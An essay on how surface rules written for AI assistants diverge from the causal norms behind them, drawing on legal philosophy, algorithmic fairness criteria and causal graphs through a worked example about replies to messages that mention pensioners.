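# When rules written over surface features miss the causal norm behind them

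## Rules, their purposes and causal graphs

Companies that build AI assistants steer them partly through written rules, which they use in training or put in the instructions an assistant receives before a conversation starts. Many of these are surface rules, whose conditions mention only surface features. A surface feature is something a person or program can identify in an input or output without knowing what caused it, such as a word, a name or the tone of a reply. The developer often has in mind a causal norm, which is about what may or may not influence a response or an outcome. For example, "Never be rude when a message contains a foreign name" is a surface rule, and the norm behind it is presumably that the name must not cause a rude reply.

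Two older literatures are relevant to the gap between a rule written over surface features and the causal norm behind it. Legal philosophers study how a rule's wording relates to its purpose. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed ways to state precisely what influences what, and researchers on algorithmic discrimination have applied these methods to decisions about people.

Developers have a practical reason to write surface rules anyway. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rulebook for its models, points out that an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current conversation. The conversation rarely shows the user's intent, their wider situation or what will happen to the answer.

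### One rule, three readings

Suppose a developer gives an assistant the rule "never respond negatively to X", where X is any message that mentions a certain group. Let the group be pensioners. The rule then has at least three readings:

1. No message that mentions pensioners gets a negative reply.
2. Negative replies are equally frequent among messages that mention pensioners and messages that don't.
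3. The mention of pensioners never makes a reply negative.

These sound like versions of one idea, but three messages are enough to pull them apart.

A user writes, "You useless machine, you're as slow as a pensioner. Fix my spreadsheet." The assistant fixes the spreadsheet and curtly asks the user to drop the insults. The reply breaks the rule on the first reading because the message mentions pensioners and the reply is negative. It doesn't break the rule on the third reading, because the abuse caused the curtness, and the reply would be the same if the user had written "snail" instead of "pensioner".

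Another user writes, "My mother is a pensioner and wants to learn programming. Where should she start?" The assistant suggests that she find an easier hobby. If the mother had been a nurse, it would have listed some courses. The reply breaks the rule on the first and third readings, but may well pass on the second. If the assistant is unusually gentle with other messages about pensioners, the two rates can be equal, and the average won't reveal the discouraging answer about the mother.

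The last message, from a cooking forum, is "This recipe is garbage and so are you." It doesn't mention pensioners, and the assistant answers curtly. The first and third readings don't apply to it, but the second does, because the reply adds to the count of negative replies to messages that don't mention pensioners. If that count is already the higher one, the reply widens the gap. One way for the developer to close the gap would be to make the assistant ruder to people who mention pensioners, which nobody who wrote the rule wanted.

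For a single reply, then, the first reading is stricter than the third. The stricter reading isn't clearly the safer choice, because an assistant that followed it would have to stay pleasant under any abuse that contained the right word. Users who discovered this could keep it polite by adding "pensioner" to an insult. The second reading applies to a body of replies as a whole and can't be used to judge a single reply, so it is neither stricter nor looser than the others.

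Real rulebooks contain norms of the third kind. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to uphold fairness by ignoring irrelevant details, and gives the example of a user who submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice for grading. The first time, the student's name is Mike and the proof gets 5 out of 5. The second time, the name is Maria, and a score of 4.5 counts as a violation because only the name has changed. The norm requires that the name make no difference to the mark, but not that students called Maria always get good marks or that Marias and Mikes get the same marks on average.

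### Wording and purpose

The standard example of a rule that diverges from its purpose comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, in which whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that logic does not dictate.

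His contemporary Lon Fuller replied with a case that seems to lie in the core. Some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude this one. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what it is for.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, accepts the problem but not Fuller's account of it. He argues that the truck is puzzling only because the word "vehicle" covers it, whatever the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have thought of the rule. Schauer also thinks the truck is a slightly unfortunate example, since something fixed to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle. He prefers Fuller's case of a station that bans sleeping to keep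 people from living there. A passenger who nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train is physiologically asleep, so the word "sleeping" clearly applies.

Both problems also arise in rules for AI systems. "Respond negatively" has a wide penumbra, and it is unclear whether it covers a refusal or a correction of somebody's arithmetic. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) applies Hart's scheme to language models and notes that a model will interpret a rule through its own opaque sense of the words, which may differ from what the researchers wanted. Caputo proposes that people judge concrete applications of a principle, much as courts build up precedents, so that the words acquire a more definite meaning. This is a sensible remedy for vagueness, but the message about the spreadsheet needs a different one because it resembles the case of the sleeping passenger. The mention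 is explicit and the reply is plainly negative, so a sharper definition of either term would not correct the verdict.

Lawyers have names for the two directions in which a rule can miss. It is over-inclusive where it forbids cases that its purpose would allow, and under-inclusive where it allows cases that its purpose would forbid. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses a restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed". The rule is over-inclusive for a well-behaved seeing-eye dog and under-inclusive for bears and pigs. A minimum driving age of sixteen errs both ways at once, since some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't. Schauer expects this of rules in general. They are generalizations, and most generalizations hold only as a matter of probability. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may one day meet a case that its author could not have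 imagined. (He does not conclude that people should give up such rules, and defends following some of them even where they misfire.)

Whether a rule is over- or under-inclusive depends on its purpose as much as on its words. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on laws about new technology, shows this with Hart's park. If the sole purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban on vehicles is over-inclusive, because many vehicles burn no diesel. If the purpose is to prevent loud music, the same ban is under-inclusive, because most speakers are not in vehicles. The article connects this to AI safety research, which distinguishes three specifications of a system. The ideal specification would fully match the designers' wishes, the design specification is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed specification best describes what the system ends up doing.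 In the running example, the causal norm corresponds to the ideal specification and the surface rule to the design specification. The revealed specification describes what the trained assistant responds to, which need not match either.

Developers have found this problem in their own rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss the surface rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" and worry about the unusual cases in which following it isn't in the person's interest. OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar correction. Its prohibition on hateful content includes an example in which a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful. The request touches on protected groups and asks for criticism, but OpenAI counts refusing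 it as the violation.

On its first reading, the rule about pensioners is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. It wrongly covers the insult about the spreadsheet. It fails to cover the same discouraging answer about programming when a user writes that her mother "has just started drawing her state pension", because her message lacks the word that triggers the rule. It also misses a polite reply that names two courses when a nurse would have been given ten.

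Ordinary surface rules, such as those for parks and restaurants, also rest on causal beliefs. A 1993 review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* in the Alberta Law Review reports his view that a rule is justified by a probabilistic causal link between the feature it names and the harm. A restaurant bans dogs because being a dog makes annoying behaviour more likely. The owner could ban annoying animals instead, since anyone can see annoying behaviour, though this would lead to some arguments at the door. The developer can't make the same change, because the harm is the influence of the mention itself, which a transcript doesn't show. Suppose two assistants both tell the mother to find an easier hobby, one because she is a pensioner and the other because it discourages every beginner. Only the first breaks the norm, although the messages and replies are identical. OpenAI describes a similar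 gap in training, where a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### The example as a causal graph

To explain what separates the two assistants, we need to describe how their replies come about, which we can do with a causal graph. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly causes the second. Five variables are enough for the running example.

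| Variable | What it records | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| S | the forum the message comes from | none in the graph |
| G | whether the message mentions the group | S |
| C | whether the message is abusive | S |
| T | whether it asks for something that calls for caution | G |
| D | how negative the reply is | G, T and C |

The arrows are therefore S→G, S→C, G→T, G→D, T→D and C→D. The first two represent differences between forums. Users of a politics board where people quarrel about pension reform often mention pensioners and often insult the assistant, while users of a cooking board do both less. The arrow G→T represents cases in which the mention changes what a sensible answer has to consider. A request to plan a long midday walk in August needs more care if the walkers are pensioners than if they are students. The last three arrows are included because the mention itself, the need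 for caution and the abuse may each influence the reply.

The missing arrows are assumptions as much as the drawn ones are, and somebody would have to defend them for a real system. No arrow runs from S to D, so the forum affects the reply only through what is in the message. No arrow runs from G to C, so mentioning pensioners does not in itself make a message abusive. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) likewise treats causal graphs as a way to organize assumptions about the process that generates the data.

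A structural causal model adds to the graph an equation for each variable, which sets its value from its direct causes and a noise term for everything the graph leaves out:

```
S = N_S
G = f_G(S, N_G)
C = f_C(S, N_C)
T = f_T(G, N_T)
D = f_D(G, T, C, N_D)
```

The noise terms are independent of one another. Each equation is a one-way assignment in which the right-hand side determines the left. Since the arrows never form a loop, anyone who knows the noise values can start from S and compute the rest. The assistant is the last equation, f_D. An assistant that discourages only pensioners and one that discourages every beginner have different functions f_D, but both functions return the same value for the mother's message.

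An intervention sets a variable from outside. The intervention do(G = 1) replaces the equation for G with the constant 1, which removes the arrow from S to G, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In practice, this would mean adding a mention of pensioners to each incoming message, whatever forum it came from, and letting the assistant answer. T and D may change because they are downstream of G, while S and C keep their values.

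Observing that G = 1 is different from setting G = 1, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all messages come from a politics board, where 80% mention pensioners (G = 1) and 50% are abusive, and half from a cooking board, where 20% mention them and 10% are abusive. Within each board, mentions and abuse are independent. An assistant replies negatively to all abusive messages and only to those. Four in five messages that mention pensioners come from the politics board, so 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% of them get a negative reply. Only one in five messages without a mention comes from that board, so the share is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. An intervention sets G independently of the board, so the share of negative replies is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% under both do(G = 1) and do(G = 0).

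On the first reading, this assistant breaks the rule in 42% of messages that mention pensioners. It also breaks the rule on the second reading, because the rates differ (42% against 18%). On the third reading it does not break the rule, because f_D does not depend on G.

The first two readings are observational criteria, tests that depend only on the joint distribution of the observed variables. A developer can check both by counting in a log. The second is what the literature on algorithmic fairness calls demographic parity, the demand that a decision be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as gender or race. The third reading asks what would happen under an intervention. In its simplest form it requires

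P(D | do(G = 1)) = P(D | do(G = 0)).

Kilbertus and colleagues note that several structural models with different arrows can usually produce the same joint distribution, so a developer generally can't determine from a log alone whether an assistant follows the third reading. The equation is also a little weaker than the reading it represents, because it compares whole distributions, which could match even if the mention made some replies harsher and others kinder. A stricter version compares each message with itself, holding the noise terms fixed and changing only G.

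### Where the rule and the norm come apart

The rule can miss the norm on this graph in three ways: there may be a common cause, a legitimate path may run alongside an illegitimate one, or a feature may be only a proxy for what matters.

The forum, S, is a common cause of G and C. A variable that makes two others vary together in this way, though neither affects the other, is called a confounder. The forum also affects the reply through C, which produced the gap between 42% and 18% even though the assistant ignores mentions altogether. It would therefore be wrong to read the gap as hostility to pensioners. To train the gap away, a developer would have to make the assistant either more tolerant of abuse on the politics board or ruder to people on the cooking board.

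T raises a different problem because it is a mediator, a variable through which G affects D. Asked to plan the August walk for pensioners, a good assistant warns about the heat and perhaps advises against walking at midday. For students, it might just plan the walk. Mentioning pensioners has caused the more negative reply, so the assistant has broken the rule on the third reading, though few people would object to the warning. They would object if the assistant added that pensioners had better stay at home. The warning results from the path G→T→D and the sneer from G→D, and an intervention on G affects D through both. The third reading is therefore still too coarse. A norm that tells the two apart has to refer to path-specific effects, which are the effects of one variable on another along chosen arrows only.

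Kilbertus and colleagues discuss the best-known real case with this structure, admissions to the university at Berkeley. The overall admission rate was lower for women than for men because women applied to more competitive departments; after adjustment for department, women did slightly better. Gender influenced the choice of department, which in turn influenced admission. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if the protected attribute influences it but its use in the decision is accepted as legitimate. Somebody has to judge whether to accept it, because a graph can't determine whether caution about heat is a fair reason for a discouraging reply, or whether the choice of department is a fair reason for a lower admission rate.

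A rule can also use a proxy, an observable feature that stands for the attribute that matters or carries information about it. In the invented numbers, G carries information about C, and a developer who wanted to protect the assistant from abuse might write a rule over mentions of pensioners because they are easier to detect. The rule would catch 70% of the abusive messages, but 58% of the messages it caught would be harmless. The Model Spec rejects a proxy of this kind, the word "bomb" as a sign that the user intends to build one. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the assistant should calculate it, because OpenAI holds that merely mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. If the user adds that he wants to procure enough explosives, the assistant should decline the same calculation.

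Proxies can also stand for the group itself. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a protected attribute, such as race or gender, from the features that convey it to an algorithm, such as a name, a person's appearance in a picture or the language spoken at home. One of their practical reasons is that an experimenter can change the name on a form but can't assign someone a different race. The distinction also points to a problem for the developer with the rule about pensioners, because an assistant that never reacts to the word "pensioner" may still react to a message signed by Mildred, a retired schoolteacher.

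## Confounding: why the same observed behaviour can keep or break a norm

A confounder can give a blameless assistant the same bad record as a prejudiced one. For example, a log might contain 1,000 messages, excluding requests that call for caution. Of the 500 that mention pensioners, 200 are abusive, compared with 50 of the 500 that don't. As before, the forum accounts for the difference in abuse rates.

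Suppose two assistants answer these messages. The even-handed one objects only to abuse, so it replies negatively to 40% of the messages that mention pensioners (200 of 500) and to 10% of the others (50 of 500). The biased one ignores abuse and replies negatively to a random 40% of the messages that mention pensioners and a random 10% of the others. A developer who counts mentions and negative replies will find the same rates for both.

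Yet only the biased assistant breaks the norm that a mention of pensioners must not make a reply negative, as an intervention would show. The even-handed assistant would object to the same 250 abusive messages out of 1,000, or 25%, whether someone added the mention to every message or removed it from all of them. The biased assistant would object to 40% of the messages with the mention added and 10% with it removed.

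### What the rule does to an assistant that keeps the norm

A developer who sees 40% against 10% may conclude that the assistant is hostile to pensioners and train it to follow the rule "never respond negatively to X". The result depends on whether the developer takes "never" literally or asks for equal rates. The table gives the number of negative replies in each part of the log.

| Assistant | Abusive, mention (200 messages) | Harmless, mention (300) | Abusive, no mention (50) | Harmless, no mention (450) |
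|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased (on average) | 80 | 120 | 5 | 45 |
| Even-handed | 200 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Even-handed, retrained never to object to a message with a mention | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Even-handed, retrained to equal rates of 10% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Even-handed, retrained to equal rates of 40% | 200 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

If "never" is taken literally, the even-handed assistant has to let all 200 abusive messages about pensioners pass. If both rates are 10%, it can object to only 50 of them, and 150 pass. The developer could raise the other rate to 40%, but then the assistant has to scold 150 people who did nothing wrong. Any common rate between 10% and 40% produces at least 150 mistakes in total, and the developer can only choose how to divide them between abusive messages that pass and harmless ones that are scolded.

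The retraining also makes an assistant that kept the norm break it. After training on "never", the assistant allows an insult that contains the word "pensioner" but objects if the word is "snail" instead. After training to equal rates of 10%, it has a one-in-four chance of objecting to an abusive message with a mention, but always objects to the same message without the mention.

This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Take any assistant that ignores mentions, and let it object to a share *a* of abusive messages and a share *b* of harmless ones. Its two rates are

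0.4*a* + 0.6*b* with a mention, and 0.1*a* + 0.9*b* without one.

The rates are equal only if *a* = *b*, which means the assistant ignores abuse too. If abuse is more common in one half of the log, an assistant that responds to abuse at all can equalize the rates only by also responding to mentions.

Equal rates would improve the biased assistant. If it were trained to object to 10% of messages everywhere, it would still judge abuse poorly, but it would no longer respond to the mention. The same correction would make the other assistant worse, and the developer can't tell from the two rates which assistant they have.

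Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise both objections to requiring equal acceptance rates in decisions such as lending. A bank can satisfy the criterion by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. They note that this can happen without malice if the bank has little data on one of the groups. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in how often they repay, much as it rules out the even-handed assistant.

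Their alternative is equalized odds, which requires the decision to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. A bank would compare applicants who repay only with others who repay, and applicants who default only with others who default. Similarly, the developer can tell the two assistants apart by logging whether each message is abusive and comparing it only with messages of the same kind. The even-handed assistant objects to 100% of abusive messages with or without a mention, while the biased one objects to 40% of those with a mention and 10% of those without.

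The column is enough only if it captures what the assistant reacts to. Suppose the people who label the log overlook sneering, but the assistant replies negatively to sneers as well as open abuse. If 60 of the 300 "harmless" messages that mention pensioners are sneers, against 9 of the 450 that don't, the assistant will reply negatively to 20% of the first group and 2% of the second. It will look biased again, although mentions of pensioners still don't affect its replies. Hardt and colleagues constructed a case in which recording more information doesn't solve the problem.

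### Two lenders with the same data

Their example is a score, such as a credit score, with two possible accounts of how it came about. The score seems fair under one account and unfair under the other, but the recorded variables have the same joint distribution in both.

In the profiling scenario, one group repays loans more often than the other. An applicant's financial record reflects whether he is someone who repays, and is related to his group only through that. The lender could score applicants on the record alone, but adds group membership because it makes the score more accurate.

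In the income scenario, the groups differ in income, and income alone determines how likely someone is to repay. The lender scores people by income and doesn't look at their group. Hardt and colleagues think this scoring "does not naturally seem directly discriminatory", whereas the other lender seems to be profiling.

Let A be the group (+1 or −1), Y whether the applicant repays (+1) or defaults (−1), and R the score. Both lenders' files have two further columns, X1 and X2. N is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and B is an unrecorded element of luck in a person's income. The function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

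```
Profiling scenario                 Income scenario

A  = +1 or -1, equally likely      A  = +1 or -1, equally likely
Y  = +1 with probability s(2A),    B  = +1 with probability s(2A),
     otherwise -1                       otherwise -1
X2 = Y + N      (the record)       X1 = A + B + N  (the income)
X1 = A + X2                        Y  = +1 with probability s(2*X1),

otherwise -1
                                   X2 = X1 - A
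R  = A + X2                        R  = X1
```

The two files match. Each group is the same size in both. Within each group the scores have the same distribution, since R is A + Y + N for one lender and A + B + N for the other, and Y in the first file has the same probabilities as B in the second. People with the same score and group also repay at the same rate in both files. In the income scenario the odds of repayment are e^(2R) by construction. In the profiling scenario the group contributes a factor of e^(2A) to the odds and the record a factor of e^(2·X2), so the odds are e^(2(A + X2)) = e^(2R). The columns X1 and X2 also match, because they are calculated from R and A in the same way in both files.

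Two applicants with a score of 1 show how the profiling lender arrives at the right odds. One is from the group that repays more often and has a record of 0. Her odds of repaying are about 7.4 to 1 based on her group, and her record leaves them unchanged. The other is from the group that repays less often and has a record of 2. His odds are about 0.14 to 1 based on his group, and his record multiplies them by about 55, which again gives 7.4 to 1. Both have an 88% chance of repaying, as does anyone with an income of 1 in the other scenario.

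An observational criterion must give the same result for both lenders. Equalized odds, for example, rejects the score R in both files and accepts X2. For the profiling lender this is sensible, because it amounts to dropping the group and keeping the record. The lender who uses income would have to replace X1 with X1 − A, so two applicants with equal incomes would score two points apart because they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination" and think it may be defensible as a kind of affirmative action. But it makes a lender who never looked at the group start looking at it, just as requiring equal rates makes the even-handed assistant respond to mentions.

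A larger sample would not help either, because the two distributions are identical. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in educational and psychological testing, states more generally that criteria based on association cannot uncover the mechanisms behind unfairness "even with unlimited data".

### Resolving variables and Theorem 1

Hardt and colleagues relied on intuition when they called one lender's score fairer than the other's. Kilbertus and colleagues supplied a definition that distinguishes the two scores. They start from what they call the skeptic viewpoint, under which every causal path from the protected attribute to the decision is suspect unless somebody can justify it. A resolving variable, such as the choice of department at Berkeley, provides the justification. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in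 fair machine learning* (2021), gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may ask for certain language skills, even though origin often influences which languages people speak.

A non-resolving variable exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the protected attribute to that variable without passing through a resolving variable.

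How strict this is depends on which variables count as resolving. If none do, there must be no directed path from the attribute to the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as the causal counterpart of equal rates, except that the attribute and the decision may still be correlated. If we treat the mention as the protected attribute, the even-handed assistant passes, because no directed path leads from the mention to the assistant's replies, either directly or through abuse. The gap between 40% and 10% therefore doesn't count against it. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the definition becomes the causal counterpart of equalized odds.

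If X1 is resolving, as many people would say income is, the lender who scores by income passes, because the group affects the score only through X1. The profiling lender fails, because he computes the score from the group and the record, and neither A→R nor A→Y→X2→R passes through X1. The two files have the same joint distribution, so nobody could tell from them which lender passes.

This is how Kilbertus and colleagues prove their Theorem 1. Even if we know the joint distribution of the protected attribute, the true outcome and the features, and have already decided which features are resolving, no observational criterion can generally determine whether the most accurate possible predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds, which in this example is X2. If repayment is the resolving variable, X2 exhibits unresolved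 discrimination in the income scenario, where the lender has subtracted the group directly, but not in the profiling scenario, where the group reaches X2 only through repayment.

### Why the example needs a failure of faithfulness

A standard objection to examples of this kind is that statisticians can often learn something about a causal graph from data. A graph implies that certain variables are independent of each other, or become independent once others are held fixed. If the two lenders' graphs imply different independences, we should be able to tell the graphs apart by checking which independences hold in the data.

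The graphs do imply different independences, but a failure of faithfulness blocks the inference. Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies, and it fails when two influences cancel exactly. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) illustrates this with a 1976 example from Hesslow. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects were equally strong, women who took the pill would have thrombosis exactly as often as women who didn't, even though the pill affected the risk in two ways.

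In the profiling scenario, group and repayment are unrelated among people with the same score, even though an arrow runs from group to repayment. Belonging to the group that repays more often multiplies a person's odds of repaying by e^4. But if two people from different groups have the same score, the one from that group must have a record two points lower, which divides the odds by e^4 and cancels the effect. A similar cancellation occurs in the income scenario. The lender computes X2 by subtracting the group, yet among people who repay, X2 has the same distribution in both groups. Each graph implies one of these independences but not the other, so a statistician who insisted on faithfulness would have to reject both graphs.

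The usual defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences essentially never happen. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, give an example in which a hidden common cause influences one variable with strength *a* and another with strength *b*, and the first variable influences the second with strength *c*. The covariance between the two variables is *ab* + *c*, which is zero only if *c* is exactly −*ab*. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* that satisfy this equation form a surface with no volume, so values drawn at random from a smooth distribution have probability zero of satisfying it.

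Kilbertus and colleagues reply that a predictor is designed rather than drawn at random, and its designer may intend a cancellation. Suppose an input P raises another input X by β per unit, and the designer wants P to have no overall effect on the score R. The designer can set R = λ(X − βP), choosing the coefficient on P so that its direct effect exactly cancels its effect through X. Kilbertus adds in his thesis that the predictor's equation has a special status in a causal graph because the decision-maker chooses it, whereas the other equations represent mechanisms in the world.

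I find this reply convincing for a further reason, which comes from Hardt and colleagues' own analysis.

The most accurate score already includes everything that group membership can contribute to predicting repayment, so group and repayment are independent among people with the same score. This holds for any score that predicts as well as the available information allows, not just for the equations above. A developer gets the cancellation in the profiling scenario by training for accuracy, and the one in the income scenario by optimizing for equalized odds.

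Researchers have reached similar conclusions about systems unrelated to fairness. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that control systems violate faithfulness because their function is to hold something constant against disturbances. In a house with a good thermostat, the weather and the heating both affect the indoor temperature, but it hardly varies with either. Changing the system's parameters doesn't restore the missing correlations. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellations occur "by design" in engineered and evolved systems, and give the example of genes that compensate for one another.

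Even a near-cancellation can mislead someone who works from a log. Soares and colleagues point out that in a finite sample it can look the same as an exact one. They also describe failures that arise when one variable is a function of another. The lenders' files have a related feature, since any two of A, X1 and X2 determine the third. Applicants with the same X1 and X2 therefore always belong to the same group, so we can't make the like-with-like comparison that exposed the biased assistant.

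Effects can also cancel across individual cases. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin before each reply. On heads it is curt if the message mentions pensioners and polite otherwise, and on tails it does the reverse. The mention changes every reply, but half the replies are curt with or without it. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove a general result that covers such cases. They compare four definitions of a decision free of direct sex discrimination, ranging from equal admission rates within each department to the absence of any arrow from sex to the decision. Some are stricter than others, but if there are no hidden common causes, all four allow exactly the same observable distributions. Under that assumption, unequal rates within a department are evidence that sex directly influences the decision, but equal rates don't rule it out.

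### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 is qualified by the word "generally", and its proof consists of one pair of scenarios, so a log can still be informative in some cases. Kilbertus and colleagues note that under established conditions, unresolved discrimination can be determined from observational data. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) matches particular causal graphs with observational criteria. Its causal norm is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same classification had they belonged to a different group. The paper shows that this norm is equivalent to equal rates in a common setting with measurement error, and to equalized odds in one where the outcome affects who enters the data. A developer who can defend such a graph may therefore check a causal norm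 by counting, but must defend the graph on grounds other than the counts.

Observational criteria are still useful despite the theorem. Hardt and colleagues recommend using theirs to find and measure possible problems, but warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness or a violation as proof of unfairness. The gap between 40% and 10% is a good reason to examine the assistant more closely before deciding whether to retrain it.

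The theorem is also about people who can only observe. A tester who can set a model's inputs can learn much more, because she can try combinations that never occur in a log. She could change A in a lender's scoring formula from −1 to +1 while holding X1 and X2 fixed. The score rises by two points if the formula is A + X2 and stays the same if it is X1. For the two assistants, she could add or remove the mention of pensioners and compare the replies. She does have to watch for effects that cancel out, as Mazaheri and colleagues point out. If one gene affects another both directly and through a third that compensates for it, suppressing the first gene alone may change nothing, and the influence appears only when the experimenter fixes the third gene too.

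Suppose both lenders use only the column X1, so that both formulas are R = X1. No experiment on the formulas can then tell the lenders apart, even with complete control over the inputs. In the income scenario, X1 records something that determines whether people repay, while in the profiling scenario somebody made it by adding the group to the financial record. Treating X1 as a resolving variable is therefore reasonable in the first scenario and absurd in the second. To know which scenario applies, one has to find out how the figures were produced.

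Suppose an assistant treats capital letters as shouting and answers curtly, and some users type in capitals because they have poor eyesight. A tester can establish that the assistant responds to the capitals and ignores the sentence "I have poor eyesight", but she can't find out why people type in capitals by testing the assistant. If poor eyesight is a common reason, it leads to curt replies through the capitals, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable. If people with poor eyesight use capitals no more than anyone else, poor eyesight doesn't lead to curt replies in this way.

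Questions about the world can also be hard to answer from data. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three methods for inferring causal graphs to the same dataset on adults' incomes. Depending on the method, paths that mattered for fairness were present, absent or undetermined. They also warn that two people may agree on the facts, such as that group membership influences education and education influences income, and still disagree about whether education is a legitimate basis for a decision or a trace of earlier disadvantage.

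## Path-specific effects: stating which influence is forbidden

At Berkeley, gender affected admission through the choice of department. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the overall admission rates for autumn 1973 as about 44.3% for men and 34.6% for women.

Suppose the university had adopted the norm that gender must have no effect on admission at all. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an easy department admits 60% of its applicants and a hard one 20%, whatever their gender. Three quarters of the men apply to the easy department and three quarters of the women to the hard one, so 50% of the men and 30% of the women get in. To close the gap, the hard department could admit 47% of its women and still only 20% of its men. But then it would treat applicants differently because of their gender, which is presumably what people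 who want such a norm are trying to prevent.

The third reading of the rule about pensioners has the same problem because it forbids both the sneer and the warning about the August heat.

### Splitting a gap of 0.39

Putting numbers on the arrows of the running example shows how much each route contributes. D (how negative the reply is) and T (how much caution the request calls for) are now scores. G is 1 if there is a mention and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if there is abuse and 0 otherwise.

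```
T = 0.2*G + noise
D = 0.05*G + 0.5*T + 0.8*C + noise
```

As in the earlier log, 40% of the messages with a mention are abusive, compared with 10% of those without one, because of the forums they come from. Replies to messages with a mention score 0.39 higher on average than replies to the others. This gap has three parts.

| Part | Route | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | G→D | 0.05 |
| Indirect effect | G→T→D | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
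| Spurious effect | G←S→C→D | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

The direct effect is the sneer, and the indirect effect consists of warnings that pensioners need more often than other people. The spurious effect comes from the common cause, the forum, rather than from the mention, so it would remain if the assistant could not see the word "pensioner".

Each version of the rule forbids something different. "No negative replies to messages that mention pensioners" limits D for those messages, whatever its cause, rather than limiting the gap. The assistant therefore has to drop sneers, warnings and objections to abuse, along with any negativity the same messages would have received without the mention.

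The "equal rates" rule forbids the whole 0.39 effect. The assistant can comply by changing the 0.05 in its equation to −0.34. It would then be much nicer to people who mention pensioners, to make up for the abuse on their forums.

The rule "The mention must not make replies more negative" forbids the 0.15, which is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but does not restrict the 0.24. An assistant can satisfy it by no longer warning or sneering. It can also keep the warnings and change the 0.05 to −0.10, flattering every pensioner just enough to offset the warnings' average effect.

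A norm against the direct effect alone forbids only the 0.05. Once the assistant complies, the log still shows a gap of 0.34, but this norm doesn't require the developer to correct it.

### Holding everything else the same

A US court ruled in 1996 that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, turned this test into a formula using nested counterfactuals, in which one hypothetical contains another.

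Write T(0) for the caution a request would call for without the mention, and D(1, T(0)) for the reply's score if the assistant saw the mention but the need for caution stayed at T(0). Averaging over messages gives

```
direct effect   = average of D(1, T(0)) - average of D(0, T(0))
indirect effect = average of D(0, T(1)) - average of D(0, T(0))
```

In the direct effect, which the equations above put at 0.05, only the assistant's reaction to the mention changes. In the indirect effect, which they put at 0.10, the assistant reacts as if there were no mention, but the request calls for as much caution as it would with one. The spurious effect is the difference that remains between messages that originally had the mention and messages that didn't, after an intervention gives the mention to all of them.

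The indirect effect needed a definition of this kind. A tester can isolate a direct effect by holding T constant, but as Pearl points out, no variable can be held constant to block a direct arrow and leave the other routes open.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only in special cases, such as linear equations. Suppose an assistant sneers at pensioners only when it has a warning to give. Requests need a warning 10% of the time without the mention and 30% with it. A warning adds 0.5 to the score, and a sneer adds another 0.4. The average score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 without the mention and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 with it, so the total effect is 0.22. The formulas give a direct effect of 0.04 and an indirect effect of 0.10. The remaining 0.08 comes from sneers in replies to requests that need a warning only because of the mention.

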